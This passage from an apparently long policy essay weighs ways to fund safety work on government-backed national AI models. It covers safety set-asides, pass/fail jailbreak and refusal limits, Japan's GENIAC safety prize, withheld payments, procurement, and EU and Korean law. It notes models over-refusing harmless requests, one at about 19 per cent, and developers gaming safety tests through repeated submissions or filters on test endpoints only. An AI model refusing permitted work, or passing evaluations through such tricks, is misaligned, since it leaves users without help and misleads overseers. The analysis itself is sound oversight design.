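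People disagree about whether the research achieved much. Hanna, a health policy consultant, thought the programme's basic flaw was that it had no authority over policy and no clear way to get its findings to policymakers. One of her examples is screening for carriers of cystic fibrosis. The programme asked for research proposals in April 1991 and gave eight institutions $1 million for work starting in 1992. By early 1993 the test had become cheaper and more accurate, and much of the debate was over before the studies could inform it.

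Dolan and colleagues are more positive, crediting the research with contributing to a 2008 American law against genetic discrimination and to better consent forms. Some of them work at a centre that the programme funds, but they also give ample space to its critics. They cite Lori Andrews, who once chaired the programme's working group, as saying that Watson had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". The remark is second-hand, and Andrews had resigned in protest at interference by the genome centre.

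The genome money paid scholars to study the consequences of sequencing, but it didn't pay the sequencing laboratories to change how they worked. India's safety pillar has the same weakness because it funds research projects outside the model teams. A safety set-aside for a national model would do more for safety if it were part of the developer's own grant.

India could do this through the IndiaAI Mission's innovation centre, which has ₹1,971.37 crore for domestic models. The table splits the reserved money equally among the 20 supported proposals and again uses an assumed cost of 4 million rupees a year per specialist.

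| Share reserved for safety | ₹ crore | Compared with the present safety pillar | Specialists per model, for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 59.1 | 2.9 times | 1.5 |
| 5% | 98.6 | 4.8 times | 2.5 |
| 10% | 197.1 | 9.6 times | 4.9 |

With a 5 per cent set-aside, every team could employ two or three people whose main job was safety. The government would need no new money, but the teams would have 5 per cent less for everything else. The reserved money would arrive no faster than the rest. If the innovation centre had spent at the same slow rate as the whole Mission, the set-aside would have provided only about ₹2.6 crore by the end of 2025.

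A developer can easily get round a safety set-aside by relabelling existing work. If an engineer already fine-tunes a model to be both helpful and safe, the developer can charge half the engineer's salary to safety without changing the work. A funder could make this harder by paying for things it can inspect, such as 2,000 new examples of good answers to dangerous requests in Tamil, or 500 hours of attacks on the model by outside testers.

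### Minimum safety scores

A modest pass/fail condition on safety can produce as much safety work as giving safety a much heavier weight in the total score. The Korean ministry has shown with its independence rule that it will enforce pass/fail conditions. No published rule in Korea, India or Japan seems to set a minimum standard on harmful answers.

The condition needs to limit both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests, because a model could avoid giving harmful answers by refusing everything. A funder might allow harmful answers to at most 10 per cent of a secret set of jailbreak prompts and refusals of at most 5 per cent of harmless requests. Upstage's Solar Open, which refused about 19 per cent of harmless requests in ROK-FORTRESS, would have exceeded the refusal limit.

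A model close to the pass mark can pass or fail by chance. Suppose the test has 500 prompts, so a team passes with 50 harmful answers or fewer. A model whose true rate is 12 per cent should fail, but it has about a 9 per cent chance of passing. If the team may submit five such versions, each tested on a fresh set of prompts, the chance that at least one passes is almost 40 per cent. One retest after a repair is reasonable, but unlimited attempts would let teams pass by luck.

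A developer could also pass by putting a filter on the website that the testers use and then releasing the model without it. The testers should therefore download the same weights that the public will get.

The main burden falls on the funder, which may have to reject its most capable model. A ministry that has promised one of the world's ten best models will be tempted to set the limit at a level its favourite team can meet.

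### Japan's safety prize

A prize pays for a result and lets entrants choose the method. Japan's GENIAC programme, which helps companies build models, ran a contest called GENIAC-PRIZE in 2025 and 2026 that included generative AI safety as one of its fields. METI and NEDO's *GENIACｰPRIZE（NEDO懸賞金活用型プログラム）の概要* lists a budget of ¥220 million for safety out of ¥780 million.

Safety work received an even larger share of the money awarded. The prizes in NEDO's list of winners, *「GENIAC-PRIZE」受賞者一覧*, add up to ¥560 million, of which ¥215 million (about 38 per cent) went to safety. The share rose mainly because only ¥10 million of the ¥210 million budgeted for the government-office field was awarded.

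| Safety prize | Winner | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| ¥70 million | NTT West | Proof that data, such as recordings of actors' voices, are genuine and authorised |
| ¥50 million | NTT Docomo Business | A filter for Japanese text going into and out of a model |
| ¥30 million | Trend Micro | Protection against AI agents misusing tools |
| ¥10 million each | Another Star, IPconnect, Layer8 | Secure links between agents; copyright checks; a test of AI-driven cyberattacks and a defence against them |

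These are useful products, and a Japanese developer could put the filter in front of its own model. But none of the winning entries is about training a national model to refuse dangerous requests. NEDO didn't require that. It let entrants choose which risk to reduce and let them use foreign models.

Entrants also proposed their own measures of success, although the judges assessed whether those measures were sound. NTT West reported in a summary of its entry that its system detected 100 per cent of altered files with no false alarms. That is a good result for protecting an actor's voice, but it does not measure whether a chatbot will help with fraud. A ministry that wanted safer national models could specify the models and offer the prize for the largest fall in harmful answers on a secret test, with a limit on needless refusals.

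The safety prize lasted for one contest. METI's *GENIAC-PRIZE 2026 to be Launched as an AI Contest* (2026) lists two themes for the next one: helping essential workers, and training students to build models for robots and other physical AI. A company that hired safety staff to try to win again has lost that reason to keep them. NEDO also uses contracts, which are steadier. Citadel AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems, says NEDO has commissioned it to research ways to strengthen AI safety.

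### Payment after an outside test

A funder can also hold back part of a grant until an independent body has tested the model. Let *G* be the grant, *h* the share held back and *c* the cost of repairing a fault. If the repair raises the chance of passing from *p₀* to *p₁*, it pays for itself when

(*p₁* − *p₀*)*hG* > *c*

If a funder holds back a tenth of a €10 million grant until the model passes a safety test, and a repair would raise the chance of passing from 50 to 90 per cent, the team gains by spending up to €400,000 on the repair. If the funder held back only 1 per cent, the limit would be €40,000, which might not pay for one good engineer for six months.

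GENIAC-PRIZE used a version of this for its safety field. Winners of a ¥5 million trial prize had to enter the final round or return the money, and finalists had to let the judges try their technology. AquaAge, one of the eight successful teams in the trial, received nothing because it chose not to continue. It had proposed a defence against jailbreaks that build up over several messages, the kind of attack that made up most of SK Telecom's own test. The rule ensured that the judges could test what the government paid for, but the contest lost one of its most relevant entries as a result.

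A delayed payment hurts a start-up much more than a large company. SK Telecom would hardly notice if €1 million came six months late. A start-up would have to borrow the money, which would cost about €40,000 at 8 per cent annual interest, and it might not find a lender. A funder could reduce this problem by paying for the test and withholding less money from small teams.

The method doesn't work for GPU time that a team has already used. Korea could hold back the next round's GPUs instead, but this wouldn't affect a team that expected to be eliminated.

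The tester must also be good. Kennedy and colleagues note that in-house red teams are often criticised for relying on the developer's own categories of harm, which may miss those that users would name. Their American exercise suggests a cheap way to find outside testers. The organisers opened an online qualifying round to the public, then drew a smaller team from the 30 best scorers to attack products that four companies had submitted.

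### Staff, publication and repair

Reserving computing time for post-training takes up little of a team's allocation. Korea plans to lend each team about 1,000 GPUs for the third round, which comes to some 4.4 million GPU hours over six months. Five per cent of that is about 218,000 GPU hours. Lu and colleagues list 140,000 for the whole reinforcement learning stage of Llama-Nemotron, a large model from NVIDIA, and safety would need only part of such a stage. However, a team could use the reserved hours to improve its mathematics score, since that also counts as post-training.

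People are scarcer than GPU time, so the ministry would help more by letting teams exchange some of that time for salaries. Five per cent of a GPU loan worth 40 billion won is 2 billion won. At an assumed salary of 100 million won a year, that would pay 40 people for six months, which is more people than Motif's whole development team. No team could hire that many safety specialists so quickly, but 1 per cent would pay for eight for the same period.

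The ministry could also require every team to publish its safety results. This would take little extra work, since developers that test their models already have the results. GENIAC-PRIZE published most of what entrants submitted and gave credit for openness, but let entrants ask to keep trade secrets private. If developers may choose which results to publish, they will choose the flattering ones. A Korean funder could therefore prescribe the test and ask for results with reasoning on and off, because A.X K2 was much weaker with reasoning on.

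Fixing faults after release needs separate money because the grant has usually ended by the time users find them. Two engineers for two years would cost 400 million won at the same assumed salary, or 1 per cent of the value of one team's six-month GPU loan. The funder should pay when a tester confirms that a fault is gone. Otherwise a team could spend the money on a new version with better coding skills and call it maintenance.

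### Purchasing rules

A government can set conditions when it buys a model, even long after the research grant has ended. Korea's Public Procurement Service is developing criteria for buying AI that cover reliability, transparency and risk management as well as performance, according to the OECD's AI policy navigator. Such criteria put pressure on developers when mistakes start to affect citizens, and they apply to private suppliers too.

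Purchasing rules work badly when the government has already decided what to buy. If Indian departments come under pressure to choose domestic models and only one of these can handle a given language, its developer knows the departments are unlikely to reject it. The rules also cover only the version the government buys. A company could add strict filters for a ministry and leave them off the model everyone else downloads.

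### What European law requires

The EU AI Act has no separate rules for publicly funded models. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which is presumed when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) cites Articles 53 and 55 as the source of European safety duties for general-purpose models. Only Article 55, which covers systemic risk, requires providers to do adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

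The European Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, makes the same division. It is a voluntary way to show compliance, and its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

The Act exempts models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university model that never leaves the laboratory would qualify. Lucie probably wouldn't, because Linagora opened it to the public and had commercial uses in mind, even though the company called it an academic research project. But even without the exemption, the Act would not require a red team for Lucie, because the model is far below the threshold for systemic risk.

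### What Korean law has required since January 2026

Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties for "high-performance" AI start at 10²⁶ total training operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). This is ten times the European figure. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, adds two criteria: use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Operators of such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks.

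National models have so far been too small to reach either threshold. Training compute is commonly estimated as 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The table's figures for BLOOM, Lucie and Apertus come from this formula, and the figure for Falcon comes from its developer. The estimate for A.X K2 is rougher because it rests on the assumption that each GPU carried out 10¹⁵ operations a second.

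| Model | Operations in training | Share of the EU threshold | Share of the Korean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1% | 0.1% |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | 4% | 0.4% |
| A.X K2 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 31% | 3% |
| Falcon-180B | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 38% | 4% |
| Apertus | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% | 6% |

The 10,000 GPUs planned for Korea's frontier project would reach the Korean threshold in about 116 days at the speed assumed for A.X K2.

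The Act's rules for "high-impact" AI depend on how people use a system, so they can cover models smaller than frontier systems. The areas covered include health care, loan assessments, school assessment and decisions about public services, according to CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Operators must plan how to manage risk and protect users, provide human oversight, and keep records of what they did. A national model used in a benefits office could fall under these rules.

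Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, argues that these duties protect the wrong people. Most are owed to "users", and the science ministry counts organisations that deploy AI as users. The developer would therefore have to protect the benefits office, while a claimant who lost money because of a wrong answer would mostly be outside the law's protection. Only the impact assessment covers everyone affected, and according to Cooley, operators must "make efforts" to carry it out. Park is an interested party, having helped to draft a proposal that became a model for the government's plan to amend the Act, but the government has accepted that the law needs changing.

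Enforcement is also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than a thousandth of the value of one team's GPU loan for six months. During a grace period of at least a year, the ministry is generally not imposing fines except after serious harm, such as a death. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that describe the effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Teams in the national contest would lose far more by missing the next round's GPUs than by paying the fine, so the ministry could get more safety work by changing its grant rules than by enforcing the present law.

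### One ministry as funder, promoter and judge

The Korean science ministry pays for the national models, promotes them and decides which are good enough to continue. Its minister also has overall responsibility for enforcing the AI law and running the Korea AI Safety Institute, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The NIA, which drafted the law and runs the contest test that includes safety, is a subordinate agency of the ministry. So both public bodies that checked the models' safety answer to the ministry whose reputation depends on the result.

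Two episodes in 2026 show how actively the ministry promotes Korean models. In April it asked Stanford University to recheck its count of notable Korean models, and Stanford agreed to raise the number from five to eight, as The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) reports. On 11 August the ministry announced that an American research group had listed the latest models of all four teams as notable, according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), and a week later the ministry eliminated one of those teams.

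Neither episode was improper, and the elimination reflects well on the ministry, which dropped a team whose model it had just praised. But capability rankings are public and flattering. A bad safety result would embarrass the ministry that paid for the model, and the ministry could withhold it. So far it has not released separate safety scores.

The genome programme had a similar problem, because its ethics advisers depended on the budget of the project they were supposed to examine. In 1996 the project's director, Francis Collins, vetoed their plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, and Andrews resigned. Collins said he had not stopped the group from expressing opinions, but that its autonomy needed some limits. By the following year the group no longer existed, and its successors had a narrower role. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether this was deliberate. An adviser inside a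 project can learn about problems early but is also easy to remove.

Public funding doesn't always silence critics. Park's article criticizes the science ministry's handling of the AI law, even though the ministry helped pay for the research. A tenured professor can risk such criticism more easily than an agency whose head reports to the minister.

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) proposes a separation at a higher level. The national AI strategy committee would still set strategy and allocate resources, but its power over regulation would move to ministries with expertise in medicine, finance or transport. The proposal aims to improve regulation, not to create independent testing of national models, and the science ministry would still grade the teams it funds. As a more direct remedy, a body outside the ministry could choose the safety test, set the minimum before the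 round begins and publish every team's result. Parliament could fund that body separately so that the ministry couldn't cut its budget after an awkward report.

### Objections to stricter conditions

Funding conditions would burden small teams most, relative to their size. Korean start-ups already complain that the AI Basic Act's requirements are too heavy, and Park reports that many were unprepared for them. A team that adapts a small model for researchers shouldn't need the same tests as one that supplies the armed forces. The funder can scale the conditions to the intended use, pay for the tests, and let small teams share existing public test sets. But a start-up that wants its model used in hospitals should expect stricter tests than a research model would need.

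Delay is a more serious problem in a contest with six-month rounds. Two weeks of outside testing and two weeks of repairs would take about 15 per cent of a round. All teams would face the same delay, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival, but all might fall a little further behind foreign developers. Testers could save some of the time by examining early versions while pre-training continues.

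Box-ticking is likely when a funding condition requires a document. A company can write a good risk management plan without changing its model, and an official can check that the plan exists far more easily than whether it works. Hanna describes a related problem in the genome programme, whose staff were so busy administering grants that they had little time for the policy papers they were also meant to write. Conditions that depend on a model's answers avoid some of the box-ticking, provided the questions stay secret and change often.

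The hardest objection to funding conditions is that a government could use them for political control. Lu and colleagues see an advantage in letting the government decide how a national model deals with history and national identity. The methods that teach a model not to explain bomb-making can also teach it not to discuss a corruption scandal. LG's safety test already relies partly on the National Security Act, so a Korean team could raise a "safety" score by making its model more cautious about North Korea.

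A funder can limit the use of safety conditions for censorship by naming the harms that count, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm, and by leaving political topics out of the pass/fail condition. Outside testers could also ask the model ordinary questions about elections, protests and disputed history and publish how often it refuses. A government that wants to censor its model won't accept such rules, and a larger safety budget could then pay for more effective censorship.
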